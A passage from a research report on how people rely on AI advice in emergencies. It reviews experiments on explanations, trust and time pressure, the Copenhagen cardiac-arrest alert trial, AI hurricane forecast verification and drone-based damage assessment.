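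They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. An example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take a lot of work, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. A highlighted route through a maze is also easy to check. But a list of the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend doesn't let people check the prediction, because nothing in the list shows whether the person will reoffend.

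Such checks can show that an explanation is wrong without showing whether the AI's answer is wrong. A highlighted route that crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Likewise, an analyst who opens report 14 and can't find the figure of 12,000 people knows that the citation is wrong, but the figure may be in another report.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Success meant that people with explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 24 comparisons the explanation did not allow verification, and Fok and Weld could not credit it with success in any of them. People did outperform both in three of the 24, but they did equally well without the explanation. In the other five, people could verify the answer, and they succeeded every time. Two of these five used trivia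 and Wikipedia questions, where a passage of text can settle the answer.

The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations let people verify the AI's advice, and that is hard to judge. Experiments published since then are a fairer test.

Several findings fit the idea that explanations help when people can use them to check the advice. Reasons for a car's price or a student's grade didn't let people check the price or grade, and they raised acceptance without improving judgement. Links that let people look up a fact reduced over-reliance, as did contradictions that let them see something was wrong.

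The praise task fits less well. Participants had learned the criteria for good praise and could see the tutor's words, so they could have checked the AI's reasons, but the reasons still increased over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues' point about effort may explain this. Judging a sentence of praise took about six seconds, so an explanation could save hardly any effort.

Cohen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account. Fok and Weld had classed the explanations of logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as not allowing verification, yet explanations of such questions were very effective in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have set out the argument clearly enough to check when the older ones did not, although the older ones included expert-written explanations that helped little, and a good expert explanation should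 also allow checking. The explanations of visual puzzles did not help, even though a student could have compared a stated rule, such as "each row gains one triangle", with the pictures. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to translate words into spatial patterns, while logic questions and their explanations are both in words.

If researchers can decide only after seeing the results whether an explanation allowed verification, the account can fit any result and so cannot predict which explanations will help. It is more useful if a buyer asks in advance whether the user could catch a wrong answer with the explanation, and whether that would take much less time than doing the task without the AI. A chatbot summary that quotes the sentence behind each figure probably meets both conditions. A bar chart of SHAP credits beside a flood forecast usually fails the first, because the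 credits cannot show in advance whether the river will flood.

### How trust changes the effect of an explanation

Fok and Weld's account concerns the explanation and the task, but the same explanation can also help or harm depending on the user's state of mind. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) ran the standard experiment with doctors, who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, and with laypeople, who answered science questions. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the simulated AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time in most of the experiments.

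When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Giving them an explanation in support of every diagnosis made them less accurate overall, but giving it only when their trust was low improved their accuracy.

When participants' trust in the AI was high, the researchers showed them a counter-explanation, which gives reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance, but counter-explanations worked less well when participants saw them with every problem. Across both tasks, adjusting the explanation to the user's trust reduced mistaken reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%.

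These benefits are largest when trust is low or high. Each condition had only 20 doctors. The approach also requires measuring how much the user trusts the system. Participants in the experiment reported their trust after every problem, which would be impractical during an emergency, and the researchers could not predict it accurately from behaviour alone. Still, a vendor could use a cruder version of the idea, for example by showing the strongest reason against an alert to dispatchers who have accepted every alert that month.

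People can match their trust in an AI to its performance only if they find out how well it performs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only when they were told the right answers afterwards. Without this feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. An aid official may therefore keep trusting a bad vulnerability ranking, because no feedback ever shows that it is wrong.

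However, explanations did not improve accuracy even when Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right. Feedback can teach people how often an AI is right, but they still have to judge whether each new piece of advice is correct.

### From online participants to practitioners

None of these experiments tested emergency managers, dispatchers or damage analysts. Most recruited members of the public or students, as did most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The praise task gives some idea of how trained people differ, because it compared tutors with online participants. Across all conditions, the tutors accepted less wrong advice but rejected more correct advice. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, they lost more by rejecting correct advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice. The tutors scored 71.2% and the online participants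 74.7%.

The tutors were 22 years old on average and not seasoned experts. Without AI advice, they did no better than the online participants (69.6% against 71.4%). They may have had more confidence in their own judgement without having better judgement. A forecaster with twenty years' experience on one river could be sceptical for better reasons, and might reject mostly wrong advice. But a written explanation led both the tutors and the online participants to accept more advice, whether right or wrong. It would probably affect practitioners in the same way, though the size of the effect may differ.

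Practitioners could be more careful than online participants because they have far more at stake. A duty officer may be deciding on an evacuation, while a participant typically earns a few dollars for a session. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze studies, though time pressure may offset this effect in practice. The AI was also wrong much more often in the experiments than a good product should be, because researchers chose hard questions and fixed its accuracy at between 50% and 80%. Someone who sees a wrong alert once a month may be less watchful than a participant who sees one every few minutes.

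The form of the advice differs as well. Most of the experiments use tasks with a single right answer, so a participant either follows the AI or does not. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's output can be partly right. If ten statements in a summary of 200 are wrong, an analyst has to find those ten, and an acceptance rate for the whole summary would not measure how well the analyst found them.

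Explanations could also be more useful to practitioners than the experiments suggest, because practitioners often know something the model does not. Participants in the experiments mostly worked from the same information as the AI, whether that was a listing, a maze or a list of symptoms. If an explanation shows that a flood warning rests mainly on soil moisture, a duty officer who knows that the soil sensor is broken has good reason to reject the warning. Provided that it describes the model correctly, the explanation has exposed a faulty input, though it has not verified the forecast. Faithfulness therefore matters a great deal here, contrary to Fok and Weld's view. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a fact that the AI lacks and measuring whether explanations help them use it.

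## What changes when time is short and the decision is shared?

Most participants in the experiments described so far could read explanations at their own pace. In a crisis, reading takes time and attention away from other tasks. A 60-word explanation takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so an officer who gets 60 alerts an hour, each with an explanation that long, would spend a quarter of the hour reading them.

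The harm from delay is clearest in a cardiac arrest. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%. If a dispatcher spends 15 seconds reading an explanation before telling the caller to start chest compressions, the compressions start 15 seconds later. The dispatcher is also listening, typing and thinking of the next question, and can hardly read a paragraph without missing some of what the caller says.

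### Experiments against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had online participants prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A short explanation named a supporting symptom, which participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the advice along with the symptoms, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

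In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without countdown timers on the screen. A second-best medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone would have scored 70%. Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score, advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Score, advice shown after own answer | 79% | 76% |
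| Over-reliance, advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance, advice shown after own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice shown first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice shown after own answer | 79 | 55 |

The AI was more useful under time pressure. Advice shown first raised the score by 23 points with the timer and by 11 points without the timer, but participants also copied more of the AI's mistakes when timed. Being able to check the explanation did not prevent this, perhaps because a second-best medicine passes the check. An explanation can correctly show that an evacuation route is passable without showing that there is a better one. Because every recommendation came with an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without explanations.

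In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and over-reliance was not significantly higher in the timed blocks. One reason may be that participants kept their quick habits after the timer disappeared.

Time pressure can also make people ignore advice. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of a shorter study period depended on the task.

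These results may be compatible. When time is short, people tend to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they saw it first and their own if they had already made up their minds. A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), fits this account less well. It measured how far 28 participants moved from their own estimates towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting the AI's estimate). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, even though participants had estimates of their own to keep.

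Relying more on an automated system can help when time is short. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed a facial recognition system most, and benefited from it most, when they had the least time. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, though it made too few errors to test this reliably. Even with its help, they were less accurate than the system alone.

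Emergencies also raise the stakes. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found a tendency for participants to defer more to wrong advice when more depended on the decision. People who deliberated for longer rejected more advice, both right and wrong. Extra time may therefore make people more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

### Automation bias, from cockpits to clinics

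The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s in research on automated cockpits. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that the bias causes in clinical work. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a dispatcher might start resuscitation on a false alert although the caller has said the patient is talking. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a dispatcher misses a cardiac arrest because no alert appeared. Explaining alerts can't prevent an error of omission, because there is no alert to explain.

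Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An experienced forecaster might therefore resist wrong advice better than a new colleague, but would probably still follow some of it.

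### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Dispatchers are crisis workers, unlike pilots, radiologists and online participants. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert system on real emergency calls in Copenhagen. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling calls.

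The software transcribes the conversation and updates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. The probability rises if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, and it may pass the alert threshold if the caller then mentions blue lips. The alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen without a reason or a probability.

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed cardiac arrests. It found more of the arrests than the dispatchers did but raised many more false alarms.

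| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly not flagged | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

When the model suspected a cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. After excluding false alerts and some other calls, such as those where resuscitation had already begun, Blomberg and colleagues compared 318 arrests with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers began giving resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of the calls with an alert and 61.9% of those without.

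These rates are higher than the dispatchers' overall 77.5% because the comparison covers only arrests that the model flagged, which were probably easier to recognise. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have improved recognition by only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so the trial found no clear benefit but does not rule out a useful one.

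The trial also could not measure errors of omission, because it randomised only calls that the model had flagged. Dispatchers may have become less watchful in calls without an alert.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

The model usually raised its alert early enough to help. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert when they could see it and 22 seconds after it when it was hidden. In 22 of the 318 arrests, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest despite the alert.

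Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that more education beforehand might have helped. They also recommend reducing false alarms. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw roughly 40 alerts in 16 months, of which about 33 (82%) were false. At two or three alerts a month, exhaustion from constant alarms seems unlikely to explain the non-compliance, but that is enough alerts for a dispatcher to learn that most are wrong.

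Dispatchers may have had good reason to ignore the alerts. If they had acted on every one, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That may be worthwhile if ambulances are available, but could harm other patients if they are not. Recognising an arrest also does not ensure survival, since fewer than 10% of people generally survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital.

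Zicari and colleagues examined the same system with a team of ethicists, lawyers, doctors and engineers. They call their work a self-assessment, which independent experts carried out jointly with the system's owners. Two of the trial's authors also co-wrote the paper. The experts could not inspect the model because the software was proprietary, but they reproduced the trial's results from anonymised data.

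The assessment lists the missing explanations as an ethical issue. Dispatchers could not tell which words had triggered an alert. This and their limited training may have contributed to their distrust. The assessment also suggests that dispatchers may have seen the system as a way of exposing their mistakes, or that the alert may not have conveyed enough urgency. Nobody has tested these possible reasons against one another. The time-pressure experiments raise the further possibility that dispatchers had already formed a view of the call when the alert appeared and had little time to reconsider.

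A follow-up paper, *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), is an ethical analysis rather than an experiment. It argues that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey or ignore it, so the system drives the decision more than it supports it. The paper suggests highlighting the phrases that triggered the alert, which might remind a dispatcher of something the caller said a minute earlier, but adds that dispatchers would have to understand the highlights very quickly.

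Highlighted phrases are much quicker to read than a paragraph, but false alerts would also come with highlighted phrases. If a phrase such as "blue lips" made dispatchers more willing to act on every alert, they would recognise more cardiac arrests but also send more unnecessary ambulances. The most direct way to check an alert is to ask the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, which Zicari and colleagues report dispatchers were told to do. The alert could display those two questions.

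Dispatchers would also benefit from knowing what the model cannot detect. Its designers made it ignore background noise because passing buses and dragged chairs had caused false alarms. As a result, it cannot use the gasping that often accompanies a cardiac arrest, which callers may mistake for normal breathing. A dispatcher who hears gasping has good reason to suspect an arrest even if no alert appears. Dispatchers can learn this once, before a shift, instead of having to read it during a call.

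### Later dispatch studies

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published since 2021, only two of them randomised trials. In one non-randomised study, a cardiac arrest model took a median of 72 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 94 for dispatchers. An analysis of errors found that missed arrests were often linked to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers. Neither the speed comparison nor the error analysis shows that dispatchers make better decisions with such a model.

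The second randomised trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It took place at two Swedish dispatch centres, at times when several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. In all cases, the dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had assessed the patients, then decided which patient to send the ambulance to.

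The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs later proved most worrying, or if there was a tie. Dispatchers were right in 68.3% of cases with the recommendation and 62.5% without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Random choice would have been right in 55.7%. The researchers ended the trial before reaching the planned sample size, and Lee and colleagues rate its risk of bias as high.

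Dispatchers chose the highest-risk patient in 80.9% of cases when the screen showed the recommendation and 54.0% when it did not. They may have been more willing to follow advice than dispatchers in Copenhagen because it only changed who got the next ambulance and did not require an extra one. The decision was also less rushed than in Copenhagen. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the recommendation and 202 without it, so the advice may have shortened the discussion.

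The marking was red when the model was more confident and orange when it was less confident. Red recommendations were right in 78.5% of cases and orange ones in 67.4%, but dispatchers followed them almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). A colour can be read at a glance, so lack of time can't be the whole reason they made so little use of it. Some may have taken red to mean a more urgent patient. If dispatchers had followed every recommendation, they would have been right in 72.2% of cases. On this measure, departing from the advice made them less accurate overall, though vital signs do not capture everything a nurse may have learned on the phone.

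### From the analyst to the mayor

The Swedish dispatchers could ask the nurses who had spoken to the patients. In a larger emergency, the person who decides may never speak to anyone who has seen the model's output. Suppose a flood model gives a 35% chance that a river will overtop a levee by 06:00. The analyst knows that the upstream gauge failed at midnight and that nobody has tested the model with the river this high.

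| Time and person | What the person receives | What is missing | What the person can question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:40, analyst | The 35% forecast and a chart of feature attributions | Tonight's upstream gauge readings | The inputs and the model's test record |
| 01:55, operations centre | "35% chance of overtopping by 06:00, upstream gauge out" | The chart and the lack of tests at this river level | The state of the levee, by sending someone to look |
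| 02:10, mayor | "The levee could overtop by morning" | The probability and the failed gauge | How sure the staff are |

Nobody in this chain has acted carelessly, but the mayor can order an evacuation and knows least about the forecast, while the analyst who knows most may not be in the room. A more detailed chart would not have helped, because the operations centre did not pass the chart on. A caveat is more likely to be passed on if it tells the recipient what to do, such as "gauge out, send someone to check the levee".

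As in the used-car experiment, agreement can be falsely reassuring, for instance if a regional agency's flood map comes from the same model. A wrong output can also reinforce a mistake someone has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a pathology study, calls this "false confirmation".

A group does not necessarily catch more errors than one person. If three people check a wrong forecast independently and each has a 50% chance of catching the error, it gets past all of them 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If each relies on the other two and checks less carefully, so that the chance falls to 20%, it gets past them 51% of the time (0.8³), slightly more often than it would get past one careful person. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation failed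 to report, and to follow its wrong instructions. Crisis teams have more varied expertise than those crews, so the finding may not fully apply to them.

Coordination is harder still when several organisations or countries respond together. SAPEA warns that crises are more urgent, time-pressured and complex than the other fields it draws evidence from. It treats AI as part of a system of people and procedures, because AI changes how people share information and make decisions. One of its policy options is to clarify who is legally responsible in cross-border and public-private operations.

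Roles can be unclear even in a single room. Zicari and colleagues could not establish whether the Copenhagen system was supposed to advise dispatchers or control them, or whether a dispatcher who ignored an alert had to justify it. In the levee example, there is little time to work out roles at 02:10, so the operations centre would need to settle in advance who checks the gauge, who can tell the mayor that the forecast is unreliable, and whether the analyst may call the mayor directly.

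## How do forecasters and damage assessors use models they cannot see into?

In the levee example, nobody knew how well the flood model worked at such a high river level. Hurricane forecasters now rely on AI models that are just as hard to see into, but they learn within days how far off each forecast was, and they keep a record. Teams that map damage with AI seldom have such a record.

### Equations and learned patterns

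A conventional weather model starts from measurements of the current atmosphere and solves physical equations to predict how air, heat and moisture will move. This can take hours on a supercomputer. An AI weather model also starts from current conditions, but it applies relationships learned from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations.

Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026). That speed makes it practical to run a large ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. The ensemble grew from 50 forecasts in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026.

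Nobody can follow the whole calculation of a physics-based model either, but its steps have physical meaning. If the model predicts that a storm will weaken, a forecaster can look in its output for a cause, such as winds aloft that would tear the storm apart. An AI model might forecast the same winds without having used them to predict the weakening. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, considers DeepMind's model harder to use in some ways because it is "not tied to physics" (quoted in Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*).

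Google published the code and parameters of the 2025 model in August 2026, so secrecy is not the main reason for this opacity. The model's developers still can't fully explain why it forecasts a storm's strength so accurately from data on a 28-kilometre grid. Meteorologists had thought such accuracy required much finer detail.

### The 2025 season

Norcross (2026) recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that before the 2025 season, Google let meteorologists run the model on past storms. The model did well enough for the Hurricane Center to consider its forecasts in real time, alongside those of many other models.

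Every six hours, the Center forecasts a storm's position and maximum wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with what happened. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. The table shows average errors in the Atlantic, in nautical miles (1.85 km each) for position and in knots for wind speed.

| | Position, 1 day | Position, 3 days | Position, 5 days | Wind, 1 day | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
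|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's model | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Center's official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| HCCA, a weighted blend of models | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| GFS, an American physics-based model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| Simple statistical baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

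In forecasts made three days ahead, DeepMind's model had an 18% smaller position error than the official forecast, and the two were equally accurate on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific, the model's five-day position error was 22% smaller than the official one, but its wind speed errors were larger at every lead time. A forecaster who knows these figures has good reason to rely on the model more for a storm's path than for its strength.

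The forecasts behind these results are not all independent. The three-day comparison covers 103 Atlantic forecasts of at most 11 storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to have the same error. The official forecasts are not independent of the model either, because forecasters could see its output before issuing their own.

The baseline in the last row uses little more than a storm's current behaviour and the history of earlier storms. It shows how hard the season was to forecast. Over the whole Atlantic season, the official three-day wind error was 15.8 knots, compared with an average of 10.9 over the previous five years. This looks like a decline, but the baseline's error rose even more, from 19.2 to 31.6 knots, because so many storms strengthened rapidly. The Center therefore also reports skill, the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes:

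skill = (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

By this measure, the official forecasts improved from 43% to 50%. An agency that recorded only raw errors could wrongly drop or keep a model because the year was difficult or easy to forecast.

The best-known success of the season was the forecast for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica with winds of 185 miles per hour. When Melissa was still a Category 1 storm, the Center forecast, relying largely on DeepMind's model, that it would reach Category 5, the highest category. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, told Freedman that a model's performance over a whole season matters more than its performance in one storm. With many models running, one will often be right by luck, so a single success is weak evidence of a model's skill.

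### Lowell and Isaias

In 2026, the Center added DeepMind's model to some of the blends its forecasters consult. Official verification for the season is not yet available, but Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's preliminary figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model had the smallest position errors of all publicly available models. Its five-day position errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecast. For wind speed, it was about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was the most accurate.

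On average, the forecasters' changes to the model's track made it less accurate, at least at long range. Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same in a meta-analysis of people working with AI in general. Some of this loss is deliberate, because the Center accepts slightly larger errors to keep its forecasts consistent. A county can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, for example, the model's track jumped back and forth between runs, while the official track moved steadily east. Judged by average error, this consistency looks like a mistake even when it helps the people who use the forecast.

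Hurricane Isaias, in October, gave the forecasters more reason to follow DeepMind's model. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. The Center's forecasts stayed close to the model's from the first advisory. The model was less accurate on the storm's strength than the Center's blended forecast.

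In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the Center's director, Michael Brennan, gave several reasons for relying on the model. The model had a good record, and for this storm the AI models changed less from run to run than the physics-based ones. Forecasters also knew what data the model had learned from, because the Center had helped Google train it on the Center's reviewed records of past storms. In Lee and See's terms, this is knowledge of the process, but it concerns how developers built the model and does not explain any particular forecast.

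Each AI model needs its own performance record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' model, for example, predicts storm tracks well, but *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) found that its ensemble underestimated wind speeds by 23–30 knots beyond the first 12 hours. An error that large can make a major hurricane appear minor in the forecast.

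The same paper links the error to the model's coarse resolution. But DeepMind's model also works on a coarse grid, and in KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), the researcher Kate Musgrave attributes its good wind forecasts to the added data on past hurricanes. Forecasters can discount a model's winds once they know they are consistently too weak, even if the cause remains unsettled. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that, in tests on the 2025 season, cut the wind error to about a third. Local 10 points out that the correction applies only to the single forecast and not yet to the ensemble that forecasters prefer.

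### What an average cannot show

A forecaster cannot tell from a model's good record whether tonight's forecast will be one of the bad ones. The Center's public map has the same limitation. It shows a cone around the expected track, made of circles sized to contain two-thirds of the official position errors from the past five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the three-day circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles. The cone therefore shows people who know nothing about the models how accurate past forecasts were, but the circles are the same size for every storm that season, however uncertain its path.

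An ensemble provides some of the missing information. If 900 of 1,000 runs take the storm to the same stretch of coast, forecasters can be more confident than if the runs scatter from Texas to Florida, provided that a narrow spread has meant small errors in the past. Comparing different kinds of model also helps. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett explains that AI and physics-based models make different types of error. If one puts a storm 60 nautical miles too far west and the other 40 too far east, their average is only 10 too far west. Averaging helps much less if both are too far west, which can happen because AI models learn partly from data that physics-based models helped to produce.

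Forecasters also have information that the model lacks. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. This may be one reason the official 12-hour forecasts of wind speed in Atlantic storms were more accurate than those of DeepMind's model in 2025, with an average error of 6.1 knots compared with 7.1.

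### What forecasters look for in AI guidance

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters at the National Weather Service, the Hurricane Center's parent agency, about how they decide which guidance to use and what makes new AI guidance seem trustworthy. Earlier research had suggested that trust depends on how well the AI performs, whether users understand how it was trained, and whether they can interact with it. The forecasters formed their judgement over time, and Cains and colleagues recommend that developers involve them throughout the design of a tool.

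A second study, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (2024), draws on interviews with 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. It found that forecasters were deeply committed to producing the best possible forecast with whatever tools were available. Their views of AI changed during the study and have probably changed further since, because both sets of interviews took place before the Hurricane Center began using AI weather models in its operations.

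The Center's actions are better evidence than interviews of how forecasters weigh explanations against a model's verified record. The Center tested DeepMind's model on past storms, watched it for a season and then gave it considerable weight, although Hogsett says research into why such models produce their answers is still going on. The Center therefore did not require explanations before using the model.

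Forecasters still have a use for explanations. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that not knowing why the model is right "makes us a little uncomfortable". A faithful explanation that revealed an implausible storm structure could help on the nights when the model fails, whereas the model's average performance over a season cannot.

### Drone images after Debby and Helene

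Hurricanes Debby and Helene hit Florida in August and September 2024. In *Challenges and Research Directions*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report that emergency managers there received building assessments that a machine-learning model had made from drone images. They know of no earlier operational use of such a system. A team from Florida State University flew the drones, and researchers at Texas A&M University ran the model remotely.

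Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) report in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that a model assessed 415 buildings from drone photographs in about 18 minutes. Software first stitched the photographs into a single map, and the researchers added building outlines from an existing database. The model labelled each pixel by the damage it appeared to show, and the system then added up the pixels inside each outline to give the building one label. Getting the images to the researchers took about a day because wireless connections in the disaster area were poor.

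Before the deployment, the researchers had tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.554 across five damage classes, compared with 0.175 for random labels. The F1 score for a class combines the share of buildings given that label that actually belonged to the class with the share of buildings in the class that the model labeled correctly. A model for which both shares were 55% in every class would score 0.55. The model was far better than chance but made many mistakes, and the researchers inspected all its outputs by hand before passing them on.

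Manual inspection is feasible for 415 buildings, which take a little over an hour at ten seconds each. At that rate, a city with 20,000 damaged buildings would take one person more than 55 hours, and emergency managers would lose most of the speed they wanted from the model.

People labelled the test buildings using the same kind of aerial image that the model used. The model could therefore score highly by matching those labels, even if the labels missed damage such as a cracked foundation.

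### How a weak signal changed the labels

At Dekle Beach, which Helene had hit, the field team reduced the resolution of its images to send them sooner. Each pixel then covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with less than 2 centimetres at another site. The researchers knew that these images were far coarser than those the model had been trained on, so they judged the model's results invalid and did not send the results out.

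They later ran the model on the full-resolution images, and 82.6% of the buildings received a different label. This figure measures disagreement, not error, but when two labels for a building differ, at most one can be right. Even if every unchanged label was correct, the two sets of labels were on average no more than 59% accurate.

This is domain shift from an unexpected source, the quality of the connection. The model, the storm and the buildings were the same. An F1 score measured on sharp images did not show how well the model would do on blurred ones. As at the Hurricane Center, it helped to know what the model had been trained on. An emergency manager who received the same labels without knowing this would have seen a normal-looking map.

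Another problem was that many building outlines did not line up with the drone images. When the researchers corrected the outlines of 46 buildings at Dekle Beach, 39.1% of the labels changed. The sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but misaligned outlines clearly can change labels. If an outline lies half on a roof and half on a lawn, the system counts the grass as part of the building.

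A heat map might not have revealed this, because it could correctly show why the model labelled each pixel as it did, but the mistake occurred when the system assigned pixels to buildings. Anyone can see the problem by looking at the outlines on top of the photograph, and the emergency managers did receive such a picture. But the digital map files needed specialist software, and the one mapping specialist available during Debby was soon overloaded. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which were easier to use but couldn't show that an outline had missed its roof.

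The practitioners the team later trained wanted outputs that fitted their procedures, and asked only one question about how the model had performed in tests. But when the experts in Aspen Digital's workshops were asked how they would choose a product, they mentioned performance more than anything else. People may care about accuracy when they compare products but assume that a tool already in use has passed testing.

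### Which mistakes come to light

A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, and satellites track the storm wherever it goes, so the Hurricane Center can score its bad forecasts as easily as its good ones. A damage map, however, influences where people look, so it also affects which of its mistakes they find.

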